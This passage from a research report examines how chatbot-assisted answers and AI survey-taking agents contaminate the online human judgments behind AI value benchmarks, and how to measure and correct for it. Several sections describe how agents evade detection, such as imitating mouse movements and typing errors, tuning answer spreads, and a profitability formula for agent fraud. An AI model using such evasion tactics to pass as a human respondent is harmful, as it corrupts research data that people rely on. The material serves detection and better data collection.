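Paying workers more gives them more to lose, but only if using AI puts the money at risk. With approval rates above 99%, a $10 fee deters a worker hardly more than a $1 fee. In the donated histories, ChatGPT assistance was more common in better-paid studies, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for study length. This doesn't mean that higher pay causes AI use, since difficult tasks probably pay better. Nobody seems to have tested the effect by randomly varying pay. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, only two of 127 researchers suggested that incentives such as fair pay and meaningful tasks reduce AI use.

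Paying more for the panel may help more than paying each worker more. Bradley reports that panels like Prolific's cost $8.26 for each respondent who met a 90% quality threshold, while marketplace platforms, which charged less per respondent, cost $74.43. Bradley runs Prolific, so he stands to gain from that comparison. The threshold also concerns data quality in general, not AI use.

Unpaid volunteers can't use AI to earn money faster, and an AI agent's owner has no financial reason to enroll it. But some volunteers still have other reasons to use AI. A few of the researchers who volunteered for the survey about chatbot text used AI to fill in parts of it, though nobody had asked them not to. Volunteers also choose topics that interest them, so a benchmark built on their answers may overrepresent people with strong moral opinions.

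A researcher could instead permit AI use and ask participants to disclose it. About half of the researchers who gave an opinion in the same survey saw some place for limited use, most often for correcting grammar. In a moral study, participants could submit a rating they can't change, and only then be allowed to use a chatbot to word their reasons. The researcher could pay for every submission and exclude any rating that a participant admits to having had help with. If 5% admitted it, replacing their ratings would add about 5% to the cost.

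It is hard to get participants to admit using AI. Xu and Malkin promised that the answer would not affect anyone's pay, but every Prolific participant they suspected still denied it. Veselovsky and Ribeiro warn that strict measures may make the remaining users even less willing to admit it. Researchers can correct for contamination only if they know its extent, so a benchmark may be more useful when 3% of participants admit to using a chatbot than when 2% use one and hide it.

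## What would make contamination level off, grow or become undetectable?

AI use on Prolific studies is low mostly because workers don't bother with it. Penalties explain little of this, because almost nobody penalises workers who use AI. Future use will depend on how much effort AI help takes, who is willing to use it and how much people can earn by having AI agents complete studies. Contamination can also become harder to detect without becoming more common.

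### What would hold it level

Contamination on a panel settles when heavy AI users join no faster than they leave or the platform removes them. Roughly,

share of workers who are heavy users = share who become heavy users each month × months they stay

If 0.5% of workers became heavy users each month and stayed for ten months on average (invented figures), 5% of the panel would be heavy users at any time. A platform that removed them after five months would cut this to 2.5%.

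Contamination stays low only while AI use is confined to a small group and studies are short enough that answering is quicker than asking a chatbot. Platforms also have to identify their members well enough to stop anyone they remove from returning under another name.

ChatGPT use on Prolific seems to be concentrated in a small group. In the donated histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 5% of workers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the assisted submissions. Workers who did more studies per day were not significantly more likely to use ChatGPT in any given study, so the habit doesn't seem to come from doing many studies.

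Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, gives an economic reason to expect contamination to level off. He argues that survey fraud is profitable only at scale, and that well-run platforms prevent this by allowing each person one account and limiting the flow of studies to it. This is a good argument about organised fraud, although Gordon works for one of those platforms. It doesn't apply to a genuine member who sometimes asks ChatGPT for an answer. Gordon calls that behaviour "fairly straightforward to police", but researchers approved all 60 of the submissions known to have used AI despite a ban.

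Individual researchers can also build a small panel of their own. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest recruiting broadly for a first study, then limiting the main study to participants who gave good data in the first. This should remove careless people and crude bots. It would be less effective against chatbot users, whose answers tend to look careful, unless the first study also tests for AI use.

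A serious weakness in the case for a plateau is that workers' habits, not enforcement, are keeping the rate down. If those habits changed, present rules would do little to stop a rise. One sign of a lasting plateau would be a stable share of workers who regularly use ChatGPT. In the donated histories, 13.5% of workers had its help on at least 2% of their submissions. If the plateau lasts, a new group of donors in 2027 should show about the same share.

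### Why assistance stayed flat while ChatGPT use rose

Sehgal and colleagues found no significant trend in assistance, even though the share of American adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. Wider use would be expected to increase assistance, because among the Prolific workers who donated their histories, each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with about twice the odds of assistance on a submission.

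They measured ChatGPT use as each worker's average number of messages per day over the whole history. The doubled odds therefore compare heavy users with light users, and don't show what happens when the same person starts using ChatGPT more. Heavy users may have been more willing to ask it about surveys from the start.

But if more use does cause more assistance, and the typical worker's use rose by one standard deviation, the assisted share would have roughly doubled. If it doubled steadily, its average would be only about 40% higher in the second half of the period than in the first, and these data may be too noisy to detect that difference.

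The statistical model could also have hidden a rise, because it adjusts for each worker's average use when it tests for a trend. As an invented example, suppose light users always have help on 0.5% of their submissions and heavy users on 2%. If heavy users' share of all submissions grew from 10% to 40%, the overall rate would climb from 0.65% to 1.1%, but the adjusted trend would stay flat because neither group's rate had changed. The sample also leaves out the time before each worker first used ChatGPT, which hides another possible source of growth.

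Each explanation predicts something different.

| Possible explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Heavy users were always more willing to use ChatGPT on studies | When a worker's daily use rises, their assistance on studies doesn't |
| Heavy users make up a growing share of the pool | The raw rate rises from year to year, without the adjustment |
| Workers switched to other chatbots | Histories from every service show a rise that ChatGPT's alone don't |
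| Few studies are worth asking a chatbot about | Assistance is common and steady in tedious studies, and near zero elsewhere |
| Researchers made AI use harder | In studies with no precautions, the rate rises |

Sehgal and colleagues could test the first two explanations with data they already have. Lasting differences between workers seem to be the most likely main explanation, because most of the donors had access to ChatGPT for years and hardly ever used it on studies. The switch to other chatbots is harder to dismiss, because three-quarters of the donors used another AI service at least monthly.

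### Why the flat trend says little about newer agents

The donated histories end in February 2026, and the method would probably have missed agents even before then. Sehgal's team counted a submission only if the worker sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing it. A worker who gives an agent the survey link and leaves it to answer may send no message during that time.

An agent's usefulness can also change abruptly. An agent that gets stuck on half of all surveys saves its owner little effort because the owner has to watch it, while one that finishes 98% can work unattended. Low use of unreliable agents over three years is therefore weak evidence about how many people will use reliable ones.

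By early 2026, a commercially available agent could take a survey after a short prompt. CloudResearch demonstrated this on a live survey at the start of a webinar on 29 January. The agent handled sliders, attention checks and questions based on images. CloudResearch sells protection against such agents and chose the demonstration itself, so the demonstration shows what agents can do under good conditions but not how often they succeed.

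### How contamination could grow

At present, a worker can judge a moral dilemma faster than they can paste it into a chatbot and wait for an opinion. An assistant built into the browser could read the page and suggest a rating that the worker could accept with one click. AI use could then spread from long written tasks to the short ratings that benchmarks rely on.

Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that restricting a study to phones could reduce AI use, because copying between apps is awkward on a phone, but they add that built-in assistants may make this less effective.

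Some of the growth would probably come from people who don't think they are cheating. In *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, Moss describes a client of CloudResearch who signed up as a participant to see how the platform worked. The company's checks flagged her for AI use. She had been short of time and had asked ChatGPT to expand her answer and correct the grammar. As a customer, she had no obvious reason to deceive the company.

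Agents would add to contamination in a different way, because their owners need a profit. If an agent loses its account when the platform catches it, running one pays when

chance of being caught per survey < (fee − running cost) ÷ price of an account

Suppose, using invented figures, that a survey pays $2, an agent costs $0.50 to run and a verified account costs $50. Running the agent is profitable if the platform catches it on fewer than 3% of surveys. Cutting the running cost to $0.05 raises that limit only to 3.9%, but cutting the price of an account to $10 raises it to 15%. The price of accounts therefore matters more than the cost of running agents, at least for organised fraud. CloudResearch keeps accounts expensive by requiring members of its own panel to show government identification and a matching selfie, although it accepts that fraudsters could use stolen or compromised accounts.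 These checks also don't stop a member who has passed them from letting an agent use his account.

Figures from outside survey research show that agent traffic can rise suddenly. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports data from the security company Arkose Labs on logins, registrations and checkouts between July and September 2026. Sessions by Muse, a consumer agent from Meta, rose more than thirtyfold in September, while traffic from other agents was broadly flat. Muse looks like an ordinary Chrome browser to the sites it visits, and 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified disclosure of identity.

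These figures are limited because Arkose sells defences against bots, the report gives no starting level for the thirtyfold rise, and none of the sites were survey panels. But they suggest that adoption of a single product can change the level of agent activity within a month, so an annual count of survey agents could be out of date before publication.

There is good reason to doubt that effortless help would lead to heavy use. Rating a dilemma is already easy, and some people enjoy giving their opinion. Many of the workers who avoided chatbots told Janet Xu's team that using them would be cheating, and a more convenient tool wouldn't remove that objection. Such a tool would mainly tempt people who are in a hurry or don't see its suggestion as help.

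A change in the kinds of studies where participants use AI would be an early sign of rising contamination. AI use is currently more common in longer submissions. If using AI became effortless, length should matter less, and ratings and choices should make up more of the affected answers, perhaps before the overall rate had risen much.

### How contamination could become undetectable

When a participant uses a phone to ask a chatbot about a dilemma and then clicks the rating it suggests, the survey page records only a human click. This contamination is already nearly undetectable in an individual dataset. Researchers can still estimate how common it is from donated chat histories, if heavy users are willing to donate theirs.

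To avoid detection, an agent must also move through the page like a person. Westwood's agent imitates mouse movements, key presses, hesitations and typing errors. He told the Association for Psychological Science that detecting AI outside narrow situations is "probably practically impossible". In the same article, Leib Litman of CloudResearch says that no agent yet behaves like a human on his company's measures. Independent testers would have to run the most evasive agents against the best detectors to settle the disagreement.

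Gordon also objects that Westwood never compared his agent's answers with those of real people. Passing for one plausible person is much easier than producing a sample that resembles the public. The Pew Research Center has since tested the harder task. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the AI respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

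The AI respondents in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) were too uniform. Of these respondents, 98% thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, 40% of people and 3% of AI respondents chose "not at all well". The total variation distance between the human and AI answers is 0.49 for that question, where 1 would mean no overlap, but only 0.22 for whether he is a good role model.

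These differences can expose a sample full of agents without identifying any of them. An AI respondent that says China benefits more has given the same answer as 42% of people. But Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that people chose "not sure" 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, and AI respondents 4%, even though Pew's instructions said that not knowing was realistic. If agents with this habit supplied a share c of the answers, the expected rate of "not sure" would be

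16% − 12c percentage points

At 10% contamination, it would be 14.8%. Detecting that drop on a single question would take about 14,000 respondents in the online sample and as many in a comparison sample known to be human. Averaging over many questions would reduce that number, but the two samples would still need the same mix of people.

To be strictly undetectable, AI agents must match the spread of human answers as well as individual behaviour. Pew's AI respondents had no reason to avoid detection, and a fraudster could instruct agents to say "not sure" more often. Such instructions are easy to write for one known question but much harder for every question a researcher might ask. Comparing the spread of answers also fails to detect people who consult a chatbot about only a few dilemmas, since their other answers are genuine.

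Falling detection rates don't necessarily mean that contamination is falling. If fewer participants fail a fixed set of AI tests, agents may have become rarer, or they may have learned to pass. To tell which, researchers have to run the same tests on current agents at the same time. If agents pass in the laboratory while failures decline online, that would be an early sign that contamination is becoming undetectable.

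### What earlier alarms suggest

Bad survey answers don't always come from machines. In 2018, a "bot scare" spread among researchers who used MTurk. The low-quality data was real, but Litman later used interviews to trace much of it to people abroad. His team also found online groups that shared ways into surveys, and saw people trading MTurk worker accounts on Facebook.

This offers little reassurance about AI, however, because the people behind that fraud now have chatbots. Moss recalls that open-ended questions used to expose workers at click farms, where people fill in surveys in bulk, because their answers were short or made no sense. After ChatGPT's release, the same workers could submit fluent text. If 20% of a sample were fraudulent participants and a quarter of them began to use AI for all their answers, contamination would reach 5% even if no honest participant changed their behaviour.

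That 20% is hypothetical but plausible. CloudResearch reports flagging 18 to 32% of respondents on three commonly used platforms as problematic or fraudulent. But the company sells screening, so it has an interest in high figures, and "problematic" covers much more than AI use.

Opt-in polls have a longer record of the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) on bogus respondents explains that people who can sign up for as many paid surveys as they like have a reason to rush through them without answering truthfully. Many bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want those groups. In a 2023 study, Pew found average errors nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the whole population. Comparisons between groups in a moral benchmark could therefore become unreliable well before its overall averages do.

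Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that Pew has consistently found 4 to 7% bogus respondents in opt-in polls. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a more recent sample of 11,114 people, from November 2024, in which 18% failed trap questions and 48% failed CloudResearch's automated screening. These higher rates don't establish that fraud grew, because the samples and definitions differ and screening also removes honest people. Mercer reports that a third method, matching respondents to voter records, made estimates less accurate by removing valid cases.

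The precedent from online polling is a persistent problem rather than a quick collapse or a clean recovery. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) described people who approved of everything and answered unrelated questions with comments such as "Great product". Six years later, researchers were still buying opt-in samples and had no reliable way to filter out bogus respondents.

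Absurd results helped expose fraud by human respondents. In one opt-in poll, 20% of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked young Americans the same question in a more rigorous mail survey, 3% agreed. Another online study suggested that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. A chatbot would rarely give such answers, so AI contamination could distort a survey for years without producing a result strange enough to make anyone check.

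### What researchers expect

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, but didn't ask them for a forecast. The closest questions were about how AI text affects research, whether it had changed the researchers' approach, and how platforms should respond. The answers are therefore better evidence of what worries researchers than of what they expect to happen.

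Of 127 written answers about the effects on research, 11 mentioned the difficulty of detecting AI, six mentioned the need for other ways of collecting data, and only three suggested that human and AI text might converge. These counts don't show how many respondents held each view, because respondents chose what to write about. One expected ordinary human writing to become more like AI's because so many people use it, and AI to adopt more personal styles. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect data.

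Experts disagree about how serious the threat from AI agents is now, but they expect it to grow. Westwood, quoted by Moss, warned in 2025 that the threat was "sophisticated, scalable, and potentially existential". Litman thinks critics exaggerate the current danger, but says it could become real "within a short time". Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls the threat more hypothetical than empirical for now and expects agents to keep getting more capable. Slides published by Quirk's (2026), a market-research publisher, date the arrival of AI fraud agents to "now", but the published counts outside MTurk don't support that.

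Several of these people work for companies that benefit if customers believe both that agents are dangerous and that good platforms can stop them. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. His remark is more informative because it weakens the reassuring message of his own study, and it is a reason to distrust any forecast that simply extends the flat line to 2030.

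### Questions that later data could answer

The predictions below use thresholds because a prediction that contamination will "get worse" is too vague to check. The thresholds are far enough from current figures that sampling error alone would rarely push an estimate past them.

| Question | Latest figure | Threshold | Data from | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What share of Prolific submissions involve ChatGPT's help? | 1.0% | 2% or more | All of 2027 | Repeat of Sehgal and colleagues |
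| What share of those submissions include a rating, choice or other bounded answer? | 52.6% | 65% or more | All of 2027 | The same histories |
| What share of responses come from agents on any platform other than MTurk? | At most 1% | 3% or more | By 31 December 2027 | Repeat of *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* |
| In an independent test, what share of agents does the best detector miss while wrongly flagging at most 1% of people? | None in companies' own tests; no independent result | 10% or more | By 31 December 2027 | MIT's results from the Bot Olympics, CloudResearch's detection contest |
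| Can a detector catch half of the ratings that people take from a chatbot while wrongly flagging at most 1% of genuine ones? | No published result | Yes | By 31 December 2027 | An experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot |

The first repeat should use the same ChatGPT-only measure so that the results are comparable. It should report help from other services separately, because a switch from ChatGPT to Gemini would otherwise look like a fall in contamination. It should also include people who began using ChatGPT recently, and publish the raw rate for each year alongside the adjusted trend.

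A sample of 400 respondents per platform would be enough to count agents. If the true rate on a platform were still 1%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of that size would show a rate of 3% or higher. The team would first have to test its detector on current agents. If the detector failed, a low count should leave the question open. Zhang and colleagues could supply a useful second measure by repeating their AI tests online and in person, since their in-person group shows how often real people fail.

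Answering the last question requires an experiment in which researchers know which participants used a chatbot, including some who read its answer on a phone and click it themselves. If nobody runs that experiment by the end of 2027, the lack of data will not be evidence that detection has failed.

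## What could benchmarks use if online judgments became unreliable?

If AI answers spread until opt-in panels no longer showed what people think, a probability-based panel would probably be the best replacement for most benchmarks, ideally with a small supervised sample as a check. The table compares this panel with the alternatives.

| Source of judgments | Protection from assisted responses | Protection from AI agents | Exposure to background influence | Cost per judgment | Whose views |
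| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in panel | Weak | Good on the best platforms, for now | Full | Lowest of the new data | People who sign up for paid studies |
| Probability-based panel | Weak, but members have less reason to use AI | Strong against fake accounts | Full | Several times higher | The few invited people who agree to join |
| Supervised session | Strong | Very strong | Full | High | People who will travel, or let an interviewer in |
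| Live video interview | Fairly strong | Strong for now | Full | High, but without travel costs | People willing to appear on camera |
| Deliberative assembly | Strong in the room | Very strong | Full, perhaps diluted by discussion | Highest | A small group, after discussion |
| Archive from before late 2022 | Complete | Complete against chatbot-era agents | None | Almost nothing | The public of that time |

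### Panels that people can't sign up for

Pew recruits its panel by posting letters to randomly chosen home addresses, so fraudsters cannot volunteer. Mercer calls polls of this kind "generally immune" to bogus respondents, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs such a panel, describes this kind of recruitment as "inoculated against fraud". In a 2023 Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare characteristics, compared with 1 to 2% of people from probability-based panels.

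These claims are about fraud, but a genuine member can still ask ChatGPT for an answer. Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew Research Center's work on survey methods, accepts this in Pew's *Q&A* about AI and polling but argues that scale matters more. Each member has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns an average of $11 per survey. A member who used AI on every survey would make about $22 a month, while five bots that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day would make $30,000 a month.

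That argument is convincing for bot farms, but not for a member in a hurry, who gets the same $11 with or without AI. A better reason to expect little AI use is that members take too few surveys to develop shortcuts, whereas the Prolific workers who donated their chat histories had completed about 1,750 studies each. Still, nobody seems to have published a measured rate of AI use in a probability-based panel. *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models* (Höhne, Claassen and colleagues, 2026), presented at a February 2026 conference on such panels, described the extent of chatbot-written answers in web surveys as unclear. Researchers could measure AI use in these panels by asking members to donate their chat histories.

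Random invitation also doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because most people decline. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 92% of the panel members invited to an August 2026 survey answered it. But the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who refused to join or later left, was 3%. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the population's age or education, but they can't easily correct for any differences in moral outlook between people who join panels and people who decline.

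Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, a firm that runs both probability-based and opt-in samples. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a probability-based panel as perfect, but it doesn't make opt-in panels any safer from AI agents.

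Cost is the main practical obstacle. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). If each person judged 40 dilemmas, a price of $20,000 would come to 50 cents per judgment. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid on Prolific, each judgment would cost about 6 cents before platform fees.

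### Watching people answer

To rule out AI-assisted responses, researchers have to watch people answer. Participants could leave their phones outside a testing room and enter their ratings on a tablet with no internet access, or an interviewer could visit them at home. Neither arrangement would remove any influence that earlier conversations with chatbots had on their moral views.

Survey organisations had good reasons to move away from in-person interviews before chatbots. *Still the gold standard in survey research?* (2025) compares face-to-face interviews for the European Social Survey in Great Britain with a self-completed version, online or on paper. The self-completed version had a considerably higher response rate, slightly better representativeness and a much lower cost per interview, although its data were slightly worse on some measures. Paper questionnaires might be a useful compromise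 for a benchmark because a browser agent can't fill in and post one, although a person filling one in can still ask a chatbot.

The General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, ran a similar comparison in 2022. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the survey randomly assigned households to be offered either an in-person interview or a web questionnaire first. People who didn't respond could then be offered the other. Both approaches reached response rates of about 50%, far above Pew's 3%, but starting in person cost about 50% more per completed interview than starting online.

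Before the second offer, 30% of the compared answer shares differed significantly between the two groups. The web group also had more white, married and college-educated people. After the second offer, fewer than 4% of the shares differed, which is about what chance would produce. Moving a benchmark from web surveys to in-person interviews could therefore change its human reference even if nobody had used AI.

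West, Ong and colleagues point out in *Interviewer Effects in Live Video and Prerecorded Video Interviewing* that live video avoids the cost of travel. The interviewer's time is still expensive. To use invented figures, an interviewer who cost $30 an hour and saw two people in that hour, each judging 40 dilemmas, would add about 38 cents in wages to each judgment. The interviewer also can't see whether a participant has a second screen, although someone who has to answer aloud within seconds has little chance to consult one.

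Video may also make people less candid. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, Conrad, Schober and colleagues compared live video interviews with two kinds of web survey, using 1,067 respondents. People on live video were less likely to give the same answer to every statement in a set, which suggests more care, and they enjoyed the experience more. But they rounded numbers more often and gave more socially desirable answers. Chatbots also lean towards socially acceptable answers, so replacing their answers with guarded human ones might leave much of the same distortion in a moral benchmark. Participants could avoid saying unpopular opinions aloud by entering their ratings privately while the interviewer watched their faces.

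In a deliberative assembly, people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and discuss a question before they vote. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, for example, had 99 members and a chair, and spent five weekends on abortion. At that pace, an assembly could never judge 1,000 dilemmas. Its members also influence one another, so 99 votes contain less independent information than 99 separate interviews. Organisers can keep chatbots out of the room, but members could still consult them at home between weekends.

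Assemblies also measure what people conclude after learning more and hearing the other side, which is different from ordinary opinion. A developer might prefer those conclusions as a guide to how a model should behave on a few important questions, but they would be a poor reference for a benchmark that claims to measure how closely a model matches ordinary opinion.

### What old data can still do

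Archives from before late 2022 are the only source free of both chatbot answers and background influence from chatbots. Researchers already use them as a human baseline. For example, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) compared AI text with human answers from before ChatGPT.

Archived survey data can be bad even if no chatbots contributed to it, because bogus respondents were common in opt-in surveys long before 2022. The General Social Survey is less prone to this problem because interviewers asked its questions in person for most of its history.

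A bigger problem is that models have probably trained on the published archives. Researchers could look for data collected before late 2022 but never put online. This data would be valuable as long as the human answers stayed private, though testing a model through a company's servers would still reveal the questions to the company.

Opinions have also changed since then, and some can change within months. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of Donald Trump fell from 47% of American adults in early 2025 to 34% in April 2026. Views on whether it is wrong to shut an elevator door on a neighbour presumably change more slowly, but researchers can't know that without asking people again. An archive also has no judgments about dilemmas that arose after it was made.

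An archive of past judgments works best as a fixed historical reference. Suppose 70% of people condemned an act in a 2019 survey and 76% do so in a new online sample. The six-point change could come from a real shift in opinion, AI-generated answers or a different mix of respondents. Asking a supervised sample the same question would help to tell these apart.

### Why simulated people can't fill the gap

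Some companies now ask a language model to answer as an invented person with a given age, party and other traits, then report the results as a poll. This is fast and cheap, but a value benchmark that used simulated answers as its human reference would measure how well models agree with another model rather than with people.

Pew's test of simulated polling shows the risk of replacing people with AI respondents. Smith reports that AI respondents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers that differed from those of real people by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. On abortion, the model got the overall majority about right but missed the strongest opinions.

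| Abortion should be | Always legal | Usually legal | Usually illegal | Always illegal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% |
| Simulated adults | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% |

The total variation distance between the two rows is 0.21. If the simulated row were the reference, a model that matched the public exactly would score 21 points lower than a model that reproduced the simulated row exactly.

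Switching to a different simulator would change the reference, but it still wouldn't consist of human judgments. On a subset of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it is, while Opus made it look more moderate. The errors may also be worst on socially sensitive topics, where a value benchmark most needs accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated answers came close to real ones on many questions but did worst on these topics, where the models shifted towards socially desirable answers.

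Simulation will probably improve, but the only way to show that a simulator predicts people's judgments on new dilemmas is to collect those judgments from people. For example, simulated polls put Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026. Nobody could have spotted the error from those polls alone, but in Pew's data his approval fell from 37% to 34% over the same period.

### Combining a large online sample with a small verified one

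Benchmark builders can combine a large, cheap online sample with a small verified one. They check part of the online sample against the verified sample and correct the score by the difference. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) extends it to cases where the large sample consists of an AI model's predictions.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how often a model agrees with people across 1,000 dilemmas.

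1. Fifty online participants judge each of the 1,000 dilemmas. The model agrees with them 72% of the time.
2. The researcher picks 100 of the dilemmas at random and has 50 people judge each one in supervised sessions.
3. On those 100 dilemmas, the model agrees with the online participants 73% of the time and with the supervised ones 70.5% of the time, a difference of −2.5 points.
4. The researcher adds this difference to the full online score, which gives a corrected score of 69.5%.

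In general,

corrected score = online score on all dilemmas + average of (supervised score − online score) on the checked dilemmas

The corrected score is less precise than the online score because the researcher has had to estimate the difference from only 100 dilemmas. Suppose the model's agreement with people varies from one dilemma to another with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the difference between the two samples varies with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the corrected score is then roughly

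√(20²/1,000 + 10²/100) = 1.2 points

The 95% interval is therefore 69.5% plus or minus 2.3 points. The online score alone would have had a margin of only 1.2 points, but around the wrong number. The supervised dilemmas alone would have had a margin of 3.9 points, and matching the corrected score's precision would have taken about 290 of them instead of 100. (All of these margins would be wider if the same few people judged every dilemma.)

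The online sample helps only if its answers rise and fall with the supervised ones. If the difference between the samples varied by 20 points instead of 10, the corrected score would be slightly less precise than the supervised data alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of this correction with an adjustable weight on the cheap data. The result is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with the right weight it is at least as precise as the human sample alone. The cheap data could even be simulated answers, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tries for surveys. Verified human answers correct the simulator's average error, so the method isn't circular.

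The same work states that the method assumes both samples come from the same distribution, and the method could fail if they don't. In the example, the researcher must choose the 100 dilemmas at random, which is easy. The supervised participants must also give the answers that the target population would give without AI, which is much harder to ensure. Even before AI agents were a concern, the General Social Survey found many differences between answers given in interviews and in web questionnaires.

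Suppose the model's agreement falls by 1.5 points because people judge differently when watched, or because those who agree to be watched differ from those who don't. AI then accounts for only one of the 2.5 points, and the correct score is 71%. The researcher would still report 69.5%, and checking more dilemmas would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

The researcher could draw both samples from one panel and randomly choose who answers at home and who comes in. This would make the two groups more alike, provided that most of the people asked to come in do so. Letting everyone enter ratings privately would reduce the effect of being watched. The researcher could also add questions that few people would ask a chatbot about, such as how often they go to church. If those answers also differed between the groups, AI assistance would probably not be the whole explanation.

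The method also corrects only the average score, so the 900 unchecked dilemmas keep their online answers, errors included. SSRS, an American survey firm, proposes using a parallel probability sample to help find bad data in an opt-in sample. That could clean the data for individual dilemmas, but the researcher would have to decide which respondents to distrust, and these might include people with unusual moral views.

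A benchmark could add a middle layer of labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine automated labels for every item, ordinary human labels for a random subset, and expert-reviewed labels for a random subset of those. When the ordinary human labels were informative, this reduced error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert-reviewed labels alone, both in simulations and in a test on Wikipedia comments. A moral benchmark could use an opt-in panel for the bottom layer, a probability-based panel for the middle and supervised sessions for the top. The supervised sessions should collect the public's unaided judgments rather than an expert's verdict, because the method treats the top layer as correct.

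The method also lets researchers check some items more often than others, as long as each item's chance of selection is known and above zero. A benchmark builder could check divisive dilemmas more often, where AI answers do the most damage.

### Which benchmarks need better data first

Researchers whose benchmarks use written justifications have the most reason to stop using opt-in panels. Chatbots save participants more effort on writing than on ratings, and chatbot text makes human reasons look more alike than they are. Having people write in supervised sessions would protect these benchmarks best, if the researchers can afford it.

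Minority views need protection for a different reason. In Pew Research Center's test, 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose, while real respondents chose every answer to every question. If participants' chatbots behave similarly, the rarest opinions will be undercounted first. Bogus respondents can instead make a rare opinion look common. Kennedy says that opt-in polls can come close to probability-based polls on the opinions of all adults, but that they have produced errors for young adults and for rare behaviours and beliefs.

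Close rankings are also vulnerable to unreliable online judgments, and the mixed design can correct them only by checking many dilemmas. Suppose model A leads model B by one point online, and the correction to that lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across dilemmas. Checking 100 dilemmas would leave a standard error of at least one point, as large as the lead. Halving that error would take about 400 dilemmas.

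Benchmarks are least exposed to unreliable judgments when they use a well-vetted panel and record only the majority's verdict on items where the majority is clear. If 95% of people call an act wrong, a few chatbot answers won't change the label. Paying eight times as much per judgment for such items would probably waste money that would do more good on divisive dilemmas.

### What a benchmark should report

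Readers can't judge a benchmark's human data if they know only that "crowdworkers" supplied it. Xu and Malkin found that the choice of platform affected AI use more than survey length or a request not to use AI did. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls for a minimum reporting checklist, and Höhne and colleagues quote the journal *Psychological Science* as requiring all online studies to state what they did to reduce the risk of AI answers. A useful checklist for a value benchmark would include at least the following.

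| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Platform | Where participants came from, how they joined, and the entry conditions |
| Dates | The first and last day of data collection |
| AI policy | The exact words participants saw about using AI, or that there were none |
| Checks | Each check for AI, its version, when someone last tested it, and its known error rates |
| Exclusions | How many answers the researchers removed and why, with the score before and after |
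| Sensitivity | The score under several assumed contamination rates |

Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after filtering, because filters remove some honest answers and miss some AI answers. If the score barely changes, the choice of filter hardly matters. But a stable score doesn't show that the data are clean, since a filter that misses every AI answer would also leave the score unchanged.

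The sensitivity figures are simple to calculate. The researcher puts the same dilemmas to a few popular chatbots and measures how often the tested model agrees with them (M). For any assumed contamination rate c, the score against genuine answers would be

(measured score − c × M) / (1 − c)

If the measured score is 72% and M is 90%, the corrected score is 71.8% at 1% contamination, 71.1% at 5% and 70% at 10%. A reader who later learns that the platform had a problem that month can look up the right figure. The formula assumes that the participants' chatbots answered like the ones the researcher tested, so benchmarks that publish minority views or rankings should also report the worst-case bounds.

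Researchers may have to hold back the exact wording of trap questions, since publishing it would help people build agents that pass them. They could show reviewers the wording and release it after they stop using the questions. Everything else in the table is safe to publish with the benchmark.
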